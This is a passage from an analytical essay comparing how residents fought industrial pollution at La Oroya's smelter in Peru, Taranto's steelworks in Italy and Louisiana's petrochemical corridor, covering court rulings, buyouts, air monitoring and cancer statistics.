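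Peru nationalized the complex in 1974 and ran it through a state company, Centromin, for 23 years. Public ownership did little to reduce air pollution, and the country had no rules specific to smelter pollution until 1993. Centromin then drew up a cleanup program, which the government approved in January 1997 with a ten-year deadline and a budget of $129 million. Doe Run, a Missouri company in billionaire Ira Rennert's Renco Group, took on most of the program when it bought the smelter that year, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Inhabitants of La Oroya v. Peru* (2023).

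The most important project was a set of sulfuric acid plants. An acid plant works only on clean gas, so operators must first remove the dust, and much of the lead and arsenic with it. By 2004 the program had grown to $174 million, of which the acid plants made up 62 per cent. Doe Run had finished a new system for handling slag and a store for arsenic waste, but the acid plants were 7.4 per cent complete. If the court's percentages measure spending, as several figures above 100 per cent suggest, Doe Run had spent about $40 million in seven years, less than a quarter of the total.

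In December 2005 Doe Run asked for more time, citing poor metal markets in 2002 and 2003. Copper prices roughly quadrupled between 2003 and the spring of 2006, so the excuse was weak by the time the government answered. In May 2006 the mining ministry still extended the deadline to October 2009, with some extra conditions.

The same company, Doe Run, behaved differently in Herculaneum, Missouri, where it operated the largest lead smelter in the United States. The federal government ordered it to clean up contaminated soil. Doe Run bought out many of the nearest homes and closed the smelter at the end of 2013 rather than pay for a process that would meet tighter air limits. The weight the company gave residents in its decisions, w in the inequality w × H > A, depended largely on what each government was prepared to enforce.

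In June 2009, four months before the new deadline, Doe Run shut down the Peruvian smelter. Metal prices had collapsed in the financial crisis, the company's banks had withdrawn their credit, and mining companies would not deliver ore it couldn't pay for. Some workers asked Peru's ombudsman to help make the environmental program more flexible. Workers struck for 93 days and blocked the main highway. Four of them were injured, and police arrested ten. That September Congress passed a law giving Doe Run another extension, with up to 20 months to build the remaining acid plant once it had the money. Congress might have done so without the strike, but the workers had used their strongest leverage to loosen a pollution deadline.

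Doe Run never found the money, and the program lapsed in 2010. By then the company had built acid plants for the zinc and lead lines but not for copper. The smelter ran intermittently from July 2012, and attempts to auction it failed. In January 2022 Doe Run's creditors handed the complex to its workers in place of money the company owed them. The workers formed a company, Metalúrgica Business Perú, which restarted part of the complex after the authorities lifted a suspension in 2023.

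For the first time, many of the people who decided on production also breathed the air. That should have raised w, but the new owners had lost years of pay and had even less money for filters than Doe Run. About 3,500 former Doe Run workers are still owed money from the liquidation. Grandez (2026), in *Doe Run Perú*, describes $19.4 million meant for them in a trust named after the environmental program. A chemical storage company that claims $14.5 million from Doe Run could have the fund frozen.

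### A judgment that Peru has mostly not carried out

In December 2002 residents sued Peru's health ministry to make it protect them. In 2006 the country's Constitutional Court ordered the ministry to set up an emergency health program within 30 days, but more than 14 years later the state had not fully complied. By then lawyers from several human rights and environmental groups had taken the case abroad.

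The Inter-American Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states but not against companies. The La Oroya case reached the court nearly 15 years after the first petition to the regional human rights commission. The judges decided it in November 2023 and published their judgment in March 2024. They found that Peru had violated the rights of 80 residents to a healthy environment, health and personal integrity, and the right to life of two people who had died. They also faulted Peru for loosening its air standards in 2017, when it raised the daily limit for sulfur dioxide to 250 micrograms per cubic meter, from the 20 it had adopted earlier.

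The question of what caused residents' illnesses delayed action at Minamata for years but was a smaller obstacle here. For the court, it was enough that the state knew the pollution posed a serious risk and did too little about it, so residents did not each have to prove that the smelter had caused their illness. This standard makes it easier for residents to win against a government, though a company facing a damages claim can still demand proof of cause.

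The court ordered Peru to prevent further harmful pollution from the smelter, survey and clean up the contamination, provide specialized health care, pay compensation and bring its air standards into line with international guidelines. *Seguimos abandonados* (El País, 2026) reported that two years after the judgment's publication, Peru had carried out one of the orders, which was to publicize the judgment. The government had asked the court to clarify the rest. In November 2025, the court responded by limiting the immediate specialized care to the 80 victims. By November 2026, at least six of the victims had died. That month, twelve members of Congress from left-wing, centrist and right-wing parties complained that the compensation was overdue, according to *Congresistas piden al gobierno peruano indemnizar a víctimas de contaminación ambiental* (ABC Color, 2026).

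Inside Climate News' *International Court Issues First-Ever Decision Enforcing the Right to a Healthy Environment* explains that delay is easy because the court can't force a state to comply. It can only report the state to the Organization of American States, whose other members may apply political pressure. Peru has had eight presidents in a decade, so few of its governments have lasted long enough to feel much of that pressure.

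Residents have got more from an ordinary damages claim in Missouri, where they argued the harmful decisions were made. In June 2026, shortly before the first trial, Doe Run agreed to pay 1,373 people $150 million, or about $109,000 each before lawyers' fees, without admitting fault. A judge still had to approve the settlement. Infobae's *Doe Run acuerda con víctimas de plomo en Perú por un monto* (2026) puts it at a twentieth of the original claim. The acid plants would have cost $108 million in 2004, which after inflation is more than the settlement. Even with legal costs, Doe Run probably did not lose much by paying for the harm later instead of preventing it.

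### What the furnaces did to Taranto

Taranto's steelworks opened in 1965 under state ownership. The Riva family bought it in 1995, and by 2012 it was making about 8 million tonnes of steel a year. Italians call the part that makes iron and liquid steel the "hot area". Ovens there bake coal into coke, and the baking releases benzene and benzo(a)pyrene, which both cause cancer. A sinter plant fuses fine ore into lumps and gives off dioxins. Blast furnaces then turn the ore and coke into iron. Thousands of people live beside the works in the Tamburi district, which is downwind of the ore and coal heaps when the wind blows from the northwest.

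Epidemiologists appointed by the court in Taranto followed more than 320,000 residents of the area from 1998 to 2010. They compared districts with different exposure and adjusted for poverty, which also shortens lives. They attributed 386 deaths over the 13 years, about 30 a year, to industrial emissions, along with hundreds of hospital admissions for respiratory disease, mostly of children.

A comparison of districts can't fully account for smoking or for what people breathed at work. Taranto also has an oil refinery, a cement works and a naval shipyard, so the steelworks did not cause all 386 deaths. But it was by far the largest polluter, and death rates in Tamburi remained high after the adjustment for poverty. The evidence was stronger than Italian law required for an emergency measure, and on 26 July 2012 Patrizia Todisco, a judge in Taranto, ordered the seizure of the hot area and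 a halt to production.

### Decrees to save the steelworks

The furnaces kept running while the company and the government contested the order. On 3 December 2012 the government issued a decree that let plants of "strategic national interest" operate for up to 36 months even if a judge had seized them, provided they followed their environmental permits. Further decrees, which Italians call "salva-Ilva" (save Ilva) after the company, repeatedly postponed the cleanup deadline, eventually to August 2023. The hot area remained formally under seizure throughout, but its operators were allowed to use it.

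Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the first decree in 2013. It reasoned that no constitutional right may become a "tyrant" over the others, so Parliament could balance health against work as long as the plant's permit protected residents. That protection depended on the owner and the ministry following the permit, and they often didn't. In 2018 the court struck down a later decree, which had let a blast furnace keep running after hot metal killed a worker, Alessandro Morricella. The judges said the government had put production first and neglected health and safety at work.

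Residents also went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Cordella and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2019, the court found that Italy had failed to protect people around the plant and had given them no effective way to make the state clean it up. The court said the environmental plan should go ahead as soon as possible, but it awarded no compensation for the harm and did not order the plant to close. The case put Italy under the supervision of European governments, which is more than Peru faced, but the plant still missed its deadlines.

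European Union law proved more useful, because Italian judges must apply it even when an Italian statute conflicts with it. The group Genitori Tarantini (Taranto Parents) had helped 11 residents, including a child, seek an injunction in Milan. The Milan court asked the EU Court of Justice what the EU's rules on industrial emissions required. In June 2024 the EU court answered that authorities must assess a plant's effects on health before they renew its permit. It also ruled that if a plant poses serious and significant dangers, authorities can't keep extending its deadlines and must suspend its operation.

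### The order that put out the furnaces

The steelworks passed to the multinational ArcelorMittal in 2018 and to government-appointed commissioners in February 2024. In 2025 the environment ministry granted the plant a new 12-year permit for up to 6 million tonnes of steel a year. Arena (2026), in *Il Tribunale di Milano pronto a bloccare la produzione a caldo*, reported that the Milan court set aside parts of that permit in February 2026. The court gave the company until 24 August to get firm dates for the missing pollution controls, or the hot area would have to stop.

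Both sides appealed, and the residents won more the second time. On 27 July the Milan Court of Appeal ordered the hot area to stop within 90 days, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, Corte d'Appello* (2026). The company could restart it only after removing all the asbestos and reducing fine dust to safe levels. The judges rejected the residents' demand for cuts in greenhouse gases. When the companies asked for a delay in September, the court refused, saying the right to health had to prevail over the right to run a business. Tennessee's highest court made the opposite choice in 1904, when it allowed Ducktown's smelters to keep operating.

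The asbestos finding was open to question. According to Blasting News' *Taranto, la Corte d'Appello impone lo spegnimento dell'area a caldo Ilva* (2026), the judges noted that mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was four times as common as expected in Taranto and neighboring Statte. But shipyards used a great deal of asbestos, and this cancer usually appears decades after exposure, so the high rate is better evidence of conditions in the 1970s and 1980s than of the danger in 2026.

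A deputy prosecutor general, Luigi Birritteri, made a similar objection before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil appeals. Teleborsa's *ex Ilva, Cassazione* (2026) reports his view that the Milan judges had inferred a danger without establishing it, relying on health data from the distant past and on production levels that no longer existed. Italy's national health institute had also given the 2025 permit a favorable opinion, although it had given a negative one in July 2024.

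The Court of Cassation rejected the companies' appeals on 29 October 2026. It treated asbestos and dust as each a sufficient ground, so once the asbestos finding stood, it did not need to settle the argument about dust. It also cited a 2022 constitutional amendment that bars private business from damaging health or the environment. With that amendment, lawmakers had altered the balance that the Constitutional Court struck in 2013.

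The government had prepared for this in mid-October by issuing a decree to keep the idle furnaces warm until the ruling, because a blast furnace that goes cold may never work again. An official in the prime minister's office insisted that the decree did not set the court's order aside. That claim has some merit, since the furnaces were not to make iron while they were kept warm. On 6 November the commissioners shut down the last working blast furnace.

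### The case for keeping the plants open

When production stops, the losses are large and immediate. The company that runs the Taranto steelworks sought state wage support for 8,622 employees across Italy, 6,964 of them in Taranto, according to La Verità's *Ex Ilva, niente accordo sulla cassa integrazione*. Another 4,200 people worked for its contractors. Wage support replaces up to 80 per cent of lost pay, with a monthly ceiling of roughly €1,400 before tax. In late November, contractors' workers who had been idle since mid-October were still waiting for their first payment. At La Oroya, if each of Doe Run's 3,500 workers supported a household of four, 14,000 of the town's 33,000 people depended on the smelter's wages.

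Unemployment and poverty also damage health, and no estimate of deaths from smoke includes that harm. Steel users will still need steel, so some of the pollution will move elsewhere. One bidder for Taranto proposes to import 4 million tonnes of slabs a year from Oman. A plant usually has to be open and earning money to pay for cleaner equipment, as Doe Run's creditors discovered.

The argument for keeping a plant running during a cleanup is persuasive only if the cleanup proceeds, and the record in both towns is poor. Doe Run didn't finish its acid plants in La Oroya, despite a boom in metal prices. Taranto's owners and governments had 14 years after the seizure to replace the coke ovens and blast furnaces, and the new permit still didn't require it. The Milan judges noted that the government's promises to decarbonize the plant implied that the existing way of making steel was unsustainable.

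### What each ruling did to the air

Bankruptcy made the largest difference to the air at La Oroya. No court closed the smelter. The 2006 ruling dealt mainly with medical care and emergency planning, and emissions fell sharply only in 2009, when the operator ran out of money. Most of the complex was idle by the time of the Inter-American judgment. If the judgment affects the air, it will be by changing how the workers' company runs whatever it restarts.

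The 2012 seizure in Taranto reduced pollution even though the government overrode it. The company closed several coke ovens for repairs and made less steel. The annual average of benzo(a)pyrene in Tamburi fell from well above the EU target of 1 nanogram per cubic meter in 2010 to well below it in 2013. The Constitutional Court's 2018 ruling, *Cordella* and the 2024 EU judgment produced no comparable drop, though the EU judgment later gave the judges in Milan a rule to apply.

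The 2026 order stopped all emissions from the hot area, but output had already fallen to about 2 million tonnes a year, with one furnace working, according to LaC News24's *Ex Ilva di Taranto, la Cassazione conferma lo spegnimento dell'area a caldo*. Three-quarters of the fall since 2012 therefore came before the order, and much of it was unrelated to residents. The works had lost customers, its owners had quarreled with the government, and prosecutors had seized one furnace after a fire in 2025. By 2026 the plant depended on state loans, so closing it cost the country far less than it would have in 2012. Still, unlike Chisso's old production line at Minamata, the hot area had a government determined to keep it open and a permit to triple its output. Without the injunction it would probably have kept running, at least until the commissioners found a buyer.

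### Neighbors on opposite sides

In both towns the plant's wages divided people who breathed the same air. Suppose the smoke does €3,000 of harm a year to each of two households, and a steelworker in one of them would lose €10,000 a year if the plant closed. Closing it would help the other household but leave the steelworker's worse off. Both would gain from filters that cut the smoke without closing the plant. But if the owner can convince people that the only alternative to smoke is unemployment, the steelworker will side with the owner against the neighbors, and w falls even though no one in town has stopped caring about their children's health.

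The Inter-American Court withheld the names of La Oroya's plaintiffs, calling them María or Juan with a number, because of the pressure on people who spoke up about the environment and health. Several plaintiffs reported threats, harassment and reprisals, and the court ordered Peru to investigate. After one man joined a residents' group, some of his neighbors stopped using his dental workshop. He thought of leaving, but nobody was buying houses near the smelter. Taranto was less hostile, but fewer than one voter in five turned out for its April 2013 referendum on closing the works, well short of the half required. Some stayed away because the vote wasn't binding, and others probably because they did not want to choose.

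Some workers also opposed the company. In August 2012, a group of steelworkers and other residents drove a three-wheeled truck into a union rally in Taranto and took over the microphone. They refused to choose between health and work, and they blamed both the unions and the owners for presenting that as the choice.

Workers have leverage that other residents lack. In October 2026 steelworkers in Taranto blocked two main roads and the tanker trucks leaving the Eni refinery. CosmoPolis' *Ex Ilva, via libera al decreto per il mantenimento delle funzionalità* reported that gas stations ran dry and the airports at Bari and Brindisi warned of fuel shortages. Within days the government approved a €187 million decree, though it had promised help before the strike began. The unions called the decree inadequate and asked for work instead of wage support.

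That kind of pressure could in principle have won cleaner air. But a strike hurts an owner who wants to produce, and by 2009 in La Oroya and the 2020s in Taranto, the owners were losing money and could threaten to close. Workers who demanded expensive filters would have risked their jobs. They had the best chance when the plants were profitable, but that was also when their wages were most secure and it was easiest to put off thinking about the danger.

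The next owner of Taranto's steelworks may need the residents' agreement. After two attempts to sell the works failed in 2025 and the American fund Flacks dropped out, two companies made offers by the 8 November deadline. The Italian group Arvedi proposes two electric furnaces, which melt scrap and pre-processed iron without coke ovens or blast furnaces. It expects to invest about €3 billion and employ between 4,000 and 5,200 people, with the first furnace running in 2030, according to Avvenire's *A Taranto l'indotto resta in bilico. Jindal «raddoppia» l'offerta Ilva* (2026). India's Jindal offers €7.5 billion, part of which would go to its plants in Oman, and about 4,500 jobs by 2036.

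Arvedi has made its bid conditional on the approval of Taranto's institutions and people, but nobody has yet said how the city would give or refuse its consent. Avanti Online's *Ex Ilva, Meloni rischia di bruciarsi* reported that Massimo Castellana, the spokesman for Genitori Tarantini, called the proposal almost offensive and said Taranto must free itself of all steel production. His group won the case that shut the furnaces, but it doesn't speak for the thousands of families now living on wage support.

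## Louisiana's petrochemical corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans

The 85 miles of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans have more than 200 petrochemical plants and related businesses, whereas La Oroya and Taranto each depended on one aging works. Companies keep proposing new plants, so residents have fought proposals as well as plants that had run for decades. Shintech, a Japanese-owned plastics maker, gave up a planned complex at Convent in 1998. Shell agreed in 2002 to buy out the Diamond neighborhood in Norco. The Taiwanese group Formosa announced a huge complex in St. James Parish (the equivalent of a county) in 2018 and then spent years in court over its permits. Denka, another Japanese company, stopped making synthetic rubber at LaPlace in 2025.

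Many residents call the corridor Cancer Alley. The plants' air emissions are now fairly well known, but how much cancer they cause is not.

### From plantations to chemical plants

Sugar planters once owned most of the riverbank. Their estates ran back from the water in long strips, so each had its own river frontage. After the Civil War, formerly enslaved families acquired small homesteads beside the estates, according to *Industrial Pollution and Health in Louisiana* (Simon, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of 53 studies. Many of their descendants still lived there when chemical companies came looking for land in the twentieth century. A company could buy a whole estate from one seller, with plenty of cooling water and room for a dock that ocean-going ships could reach.

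This history explains why so many plants are near Black communities, but local officials also had a say in where plants went. St. James Parish has 32 petrochemical plants, the first built in 1958, and 28 are in its two majority-Black council districts, according to WWNO's *Federal judge to decide future of lawsuit to pause industrial development* (2026). The parish's 2014 land-use plan created buffer zones around certain Catholic churches, schools and tourist plantations, mostly in the majority-white part of the parish. It left out Baptist churches and schools that mainly served Black residents.

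The parish's lawyers say that race played no part, and that plants went where the population was already shrinking. That may be true of some sites, but people also move away because of chemical plants, so earlier siting decisions could have caused part of the decline. Gail LeBoeuf, who co-founded the residents' group Inclusive Louisiana, points out that one of the majority-white districts also has a good deal of riverside land, so the availability of land doesn't fully explain the siting either.

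Residents had even less say over the plants' taxes. Since the 1930s Louisiana has exempted new factories from local property tax for up to ten years. A state board granted the exemptions, and until 2016 the parishes, schools and sheriffs who lost the money had no vote. A parish could therefore live with a plant's smoke for a decade before collecting the full tax. Governor John Bel Edwards gave local governments a say in 2016. His successor, Jeff Landry, reduced it in 2024 and dropped the requirement that companies create jobs in exchange for the exemption.

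The state argues that industry brings jobs Louisiana badly needs, and the jobs do pay well. In March 2026 Shintech announced a $3.4 billion expansion in Iberville Parish that would create 163 jobs at an average of $117,329 a year, 42 per cent above the parish's average wage, according to Business Report's *Shintech announces $3.4B Capital Region expansion*. But that is about $21 million of investment per new job. Modern chemical plants need few workers, so most of the people who breathe the air around them will never work there.

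### Measuring air at the fence

For decades regulators relied mainly on emissions that companies estimated for themselves. In the late 1990s residents began taking their own samples with a plastic bucket that had a clean bag inside. A small pump drew air into the bag, which they sent to a laboratory. The bucket was cheap and caught a release while it was happening. But each sample held only a few minutes of air, usually taken when the smell was worst, so it could show that a chemical had crossed the plant's fence but not how much of it people breathed in a year.

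Denka's plant at LaPlace, which DuPont had run since the late 1960s, made neoprene, a rubber used in adhesives, car parts and cable jackets. Its main ingredient was chloroprene, a liquid that evaporates easily. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified chloroprene as a likely human carcinogen in 2010. For cancer risk, long-term average exposure matters most. Chloroprene was easy to trace to the plant because no other plant in the country produced it, according to an EPA background paper (2024).

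The EPA (2016) explained what its measurements would mean for residents. A person who breathed 0.2 micrograms of chloroprene per cubic meter of air (µg/m³) for a lifetime might have an added cancer risk of up to 100 in a million, the top of the range that the agency generally accepts. It treats the risk as proportional to the concentration:

**added lifetime risk = 500 in a million × average concentration in µg/m³**

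Hasselle (2017) reported in *Denka says EPA estimates for chloroprene risk* that, during one year of early monitoring, residents were sometimes exposed to chloroprene at 12 to 58 times the level of 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter. Denka then reduced its emissions, but when the EPA (2024) sampled the air at 21 places around the plant from January 2022 to September 2024, the average was still above 0.2 at 18 of them.

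Short releases contributed a good deal to the annual average. On 17 January 2022 a monitor recorded 30.1 µg/m³ of chloroprene, more than 150 times the 0.2 µg/m³ level, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EPA rejects Denka's request to weaken assessment of chloroprene's risk to humans*. If that was the average for the whole day, it alone raised the monitor's annual average by 0.08 µg/m³, two-fifths of that level.

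Ethylene oxide, a gas that manufacturers use to make other chemicals and to sterilize medical equipment, is more widespread in the corridor and harder to measure. Researchers usually collect air in steel canisters for laboratory analysis, but ethylene oxide can form inside the canisters during storage. Robinson, Tehrani and colleagues (2024), in *Ethylene Oxide in Southeastern Louisiana’s Petrochemical Corridor*, instead measured it from vans, using instruments that identify the gas by the infrared light it absorbs. They made 23 drives in 27 days in the winter of 2023, passing each place at different times of day. Single one-second readings were too noisy to show typical levels, so they averaged the readings from repeated visits within 500-meter squares along 75 kilometers of the corridor.

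The mean concentration was 31.4 parts per trillion (ppt). Three-quarters of the squares exceeded 10.9 ppt, the level corresponding to a risk of 100 in a million, and 3.3 per cent exceeded ten times that level. The researchers' estimates for all 13 census tracts examined were higher than the EPA's modeled figures.

| Measurement | Average | Level for a risk of 100 in a million | Added lifetime risk at that average |
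|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroprene, lowest of 21 sites, 2022–2024 | 0.153 µg/m³ | 0.2 µg/m³ | 77 in a million |
| Chloroprene, highest of 21 sites, 2022–2024 | 1.034 µg/m³ | 0.2 µg/m³ | 517 in a million |
| Ethylene oxide, corridor mean, February 2023 | 31.4 ppt | 10.9 ppt | 288 in a million |

The last column assumes that a person breathes the same air for a lifetime. One winter month may not be typical, and the vans measured air on roads rather than in homes. Even so, the mean was nearly three times the federal level, so the true average could be considerably lower and still exceed that level.

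Industry disputes the level itself. Sheehan, Lewis and colleagues, who work for consulting firms, argue in *Ethylene Oxide Exposure in U.S. Populations* (2021) that the level is too low to be useful because the body produces ethylene oxide of its own. They put this internal production at the equivalent of breathing 1,100 to 5,500 ppt, far more than the vans found outdoors. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could detect the effect of an extra 31 ppt in a population, but it doesn't show that the extra amount is harmless. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as the EPA assumes, any added exposure raises the risk, however much the body already makes.

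In 2024 Louisiana restricted how residents could use their own air measurements. Groups that allege a violation must now use EPA-approved equipment and methods or risk heavy fines. These cost far more than a bucket sampler or a simple sensor. Poor data can mislead people, as the law's supporters say, but regulators could have dealt with that danger by checking residents' findings with better instruments.

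### Why the cancer figures differ

The Louisiana Tumor Registry, which records the state's cancer cases, has generally found rates in the corridor's parishes close to the state average. Companies and state officials often cite this to dispute the name Cancer Alley. But one study in the review by Simon and colleagues compared estimated toxic air pollution in 2005 with the registry's cancer rates for 2008 to 2017 by census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Among low-income tracts, those with more pollution had higher cancer rates, and neither smoking nor obesity rates explained the pattern. The study found no such association in richer tracts.

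Both results come from the same cancer records, and both can be right because a parish average includes many people who live far from any plant. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of haematological malignancies* estimates that about 188,000 people in 12 parishes live within five kilometers of a highly polluting petrochemical plant. They make up about 12 per cent of the corridor's roughly 1.6 million residents. If their cancer rate were 10 per cent higher than everyone else's, the rate for the whole corridor would rise by only about 1.2 per cent.

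Louisiana's overall cancer rate is 7.3 per cent above the national rate, so a parish can match the state average and still have a high rate by national standards. Smoking, obesity and poor medical care probably account for much of the difference between the state and national rates.

Small areas have the opposite problem, since chance has a large effect on small numbers. Suppose 5,000 people spent their lives breathing chloroprene at ten times the EPA's 0.2 level. By the EPA's estimate, this would cause up to five extra cancers. About four in ten Americans get cancer at some point, so roughly 2,000 of the 5,000 would get it anyway. Chance alone could easily move that number by 30 or more, so a cancer registry could not detect the extra cases.

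The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about studies that find a large effect. A 2018 survey found significantly more cancer than expected within 1.5 kilometers of the Denka plant and no significant excess a little farther out. The pattern fits a local source, but the EPA's risk figures are far too small to produce an excess that a household survey could detect. The agency may underestimate the danger, past exposures may have been much worse, or families with cancer may have been more willing to answer the survey. The tract study has a related weakness, because it used the average pollution in each neighborhood rather than what each patient had breathed and for how long.

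Truthout's *Black “Cancer Alley” Residents Win Key Ruling in Environmental Racism Case* states that seven times as many people are expected to get cancer as in the country as a whole, far more than any of this evidence supports. That is impossible, because the national lifetime risk is about 40 per cent and seven times that would exceed 100 per cent. A sevenfold figure makes sense only for the small part of cancer risk that the EPA attributes to industrial air pollution.

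Two chemicals that the EPA classifies as carcinogens were in the air at levels above the agency's benchmark, and nobody disputes that one of them, chloroprene, came from Denka. These facts support cutting emissions even without a count of cancer cases.

### Convent and St. James: plants that did not exist yet

Shintech proposed its $700 million plastics complex at Convent, in St. James Parish, in 1996. The nearest residents were mostly Black. With free help from law students at Tulane University, a group of them asked the EPA to reject the state's air permit and complained that the state had violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. In September 1997 the EPA sent the permit back on technical grounds and agreed to look into the complaint.

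Shintech's proposed plant in Convent had strong support in the state capital. It promised about 165 permanent jobs, which some residents wanted, and Governor Mike Foster attacked Tulane because its law clinic was helping opponents. In June 1998 the Louisiana Supreme Court tightened the rules on whom student law clinics could represent, but too late to save the project. In September Shintech dropped Convent and announced a smaller plant upriver near Plaquemine, where it could buy its raw material from Dow.

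No court or agency had forbidden the Convent plant. The legal challenges mattered because they caused delay and bad publicity with no end in sight, while Shintech had a workable site elsewhere. In the inequality w × H > A, the cost of giving up Convent was only the difference in profit between the two sites. But Shintech stayed in Louisiana and has since spent $9 billion there. Its 2026 expansion is in Iberville Parish, near the site it chose in 1998. Convent's residents kept the plant out, but much of the pollution they had feared went to other people.

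Formosa planned a far larger project, a $9.4 billion complex of 14 plants on 2,400 acres in St. James's majority-Black 5th District, and promised 1,200 jobs. State permits allowed the complex to emit more than 800 tons of toxic pollutants a year, including several tons of ethylene oxide. Sharon Lavigne, a retired teacher, founded Rise St. James in 2018 to oppose the project. The group and its allies organized marches, drew attention to the likely graves of enslaved people on the site, and challenged one permit after another.

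The lawsuits delayed Formosa's complex. In November 2020 the US Army Corps of Engineers suspended the permit to build on wetlands, and in 2021 it ordered a full environmental study. A state judge canceled the air permits in September 2022, but an appeals court restored them in January 2024. By then new factories, many of them in China, had created a world surplus of plastic, which made the complex a much less attractive investment than in 2018, and in 2025 it was still unbuilt. The market probably explains why Formosa did not hurry to build after it regained the air permits. But if residents had not delayed the project in 2020, the company might have had plants running before the surplus appeared.

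A proposed plant is easier to stop than an existing one. A company can't run a new plant without permits, so each month in court costs it money, while an existing plant keeps earning during a lawsuit. Closing a plant also puts its workers out of their jobs. Most people who would have worked at an unbuilt plant don't know it, so they rarely protest to get it built.

### What a buyout did to Diamond

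Diamond was a neighborhood of four streets in Norco, between a Shell chemical plant and a refinery. Its residents were Black, and few worked for Shell, while many of Norco's white residents did. In 1973 gas leaking from a Shell pipeline caught fire and killed an elderly woman and the teenager who was cutting her grass. An explosion at the refinery in 1988 killed seven workers and damaged houses across the town.

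Diamond's residents asked Shell to pay for them to move. They sued, and in 1997 a jury decided for the company. They then turned to publicity. Margie Eugene Richard, a teacher who lived next to the chemical plant, led a campaign in which residents used buckets to collect air samples and brought reporters to the plant's fence. In November 2000 she went to a climate conference in The Hague and offered a Shell executive a bag of air from Norco.

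Shell had reason to listen to residents because in 1995 it had faced a boycott in Europe over its plan to sink an old oil platform, and worldwide condemnation after Nigeria's military government executed activists who had campaigned against oil pollution. It first offered to buy property on only the two streets nearest the plant, which would have split families by letting only some members leave. Residents refused, and in June 2002 Shell agreed to buy property on all four streets, paying at least $80,000 for a house.

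Diamond's residents had got nothing from the law, so publicity deserves most of the credit for the buyout, but it worked because the price was low. Buying two hundred houses at the minimum price would cost $16 million, a modest sum for a company of Shell's size. Closing or rebuilding the plant would have cost far more, and air samples were unlikely to force Shell to do either.

Relocation reduces harm by moving people rather than by reducing pollution. It can help a family with an asthmatic child faster than any filter could. Most of Diamond's residents wanted it, which makes their case very different from that of Yanaka, the Japanese village that officials demolished during the Ashio dispute. But the plant keeps operating, and the people living just beyond the vacated streets become its nearest neighbors. A buyout may also weaken the pressure to clean up, because the company's most determined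 critics move away.

Money could replace Diamond's houses more easily than the neighborhood. Most families scattered to different towns, and relatives who had lived a few doors apart for generations had to drive to see each other. A few households chose to stay among the vacant lots. Tenants generally do worse than owners in a buyout because they have no house to sell. Buyouts also leave cemeteries behind. Simon and colleagues cite a study of Ascension and St. James parishes in which every cemetery within two miles of an industrial plant was a Black cemetery.

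Buyouts can also add to the unfairness when companies decide who gets an offer. Black residents of Freetown, a St. James community founded by formerly enslaved people, told researchers that petrochemical companies had bought out white residents but not them.

### Why Denka stopped

People near the LaPlace plant formed Concerned Citizens of St. John in 2016, when they learned of the EPA's cancer estimates. According to a petition filed by the law group Earthjustice, they wanted the plant to keep chloroprene below 0.2 µg/m³. The state instead negotiated a voluntary agreement with the plant's operator, Denka Performance Elastomer. In a later lawsuit, Denka said it had cut its emissions by 85 per cent, from 118 to 18 tons a year, and had spent more than $35 million.

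Denka said that it had always obeyed the law and that the EPA had exaggerated the danger. It hired scientists whose work suggested a much lower risk, but the EPA rejected its request to revise the assessment. Denka's legal argument was stronger, because the 0.2 level measured risk and the EPA had not adopted it as an emission limit through the usual public process. In January 2023 the company sued the agency for treating it as a limit.

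A few weeks later the Justice Department sued Denka on the EPA's behalf under an emergency provision of the Clean Air Act, which allows action against an imminent danger even if a plant has complied with its permit. In March 2025, under President Trump, the department dropped the case before trial and presented the decision as part of the president's campaign against diversity programs.

In May 2025 Denka suspended production at its Louisiana plant, which had employed 250 people. The company cited pollution controls, a shortage of qualified staff, expensive energy and raw materials, storms and falling output (Joshi, 2025, *Denka Suspends U.S. Chloroprene Rubber Production, Cites Emissions, Cost Pressures*). It wrote off about $104 million and said it would supply customers from existing stock and from its plant in Niigata Prefecture, Japan.

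The federal lawsuit cannot have been the immediate cause of the shutdown, since the government had already withdrawn it. But Denka also said that the emission rules had turned out stricter than it expected when it bought the plant, so years of pressure had raised its costs. It is hard to say whether those costs alone would have closed the plant, and a company writing off an investment has some reason to blame regulation rather than its own judgment. Most likely, regulation took away profits that might otherwise have kept the plant running through a bad market. Denka had not decided whether to close the plant for good and was considering a sale, so residents had no guarantee that it would stay shut.

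### Federal protection and its reversal

In 2022 the EPA opened civil-rights investigations into Louisiana's air permits and the state's response to health risks near Denka. That October it told the state it had found initial evidence of a disproportionate effect on Black residents. Louisiana sued in 2023, arguing that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, not decisions that happen to harm one race more. In June 2023 the EPA closed its investigations without a finding or a remedy.

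The EPA closed the case while Joe Biden was still president, so a change of government can't explain the decision. The agency probably feared that it would lose in court and that the ruling would weaken civil-rights enforcement across the country. If so, closing the case did not prevent such a ruling. A federal court barred the government from enforcing the rules on unequal effects in Louisiana, and on 15 September 2026 it struck them down nationwide, according to Legal 500's *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The Justice Department had already removed such provisions from its own rules in December 2025.

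The EPA had more success for a while with ordinary pollution law. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring about 200 chemical plants to cut emissions of ethylene oxide, chloroprene and other toxic chemicals. The rule also required companies to measure certain chemicals at the fence and find the source if the average was too high. Most plants had two years to meet the new limits, but Denka got 90 days because the EPA considered its emissions an urgent danger.

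In July 2025, President Trump gave some chemical plants two more years to comply with a Clean Air Act rule. The act lets a president do this if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. Companies had complained about cost and short deadlines, but the first condition was hard to meet because some plants already had the kind of equipment the rule required. The Vanguard USA's *BASF Opens $1 Billion MDI Plant in Geismar, Louisiana* (2026) reports that the exempted plants included BASF's Geismar site, which makes ethylene oxide. BASF opened a $1 billion expansion there in November 2026.

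Residents had gotten one administration's attention, but the next could drop a lawsuit or grant an exemption without asking them. Companies that expect such changes have a reason to put off buying filters until after an election. A lawsuit that residents file themselves is slower and more expensive, but a new president can't withdraw it.

### Residents against St. James Parish

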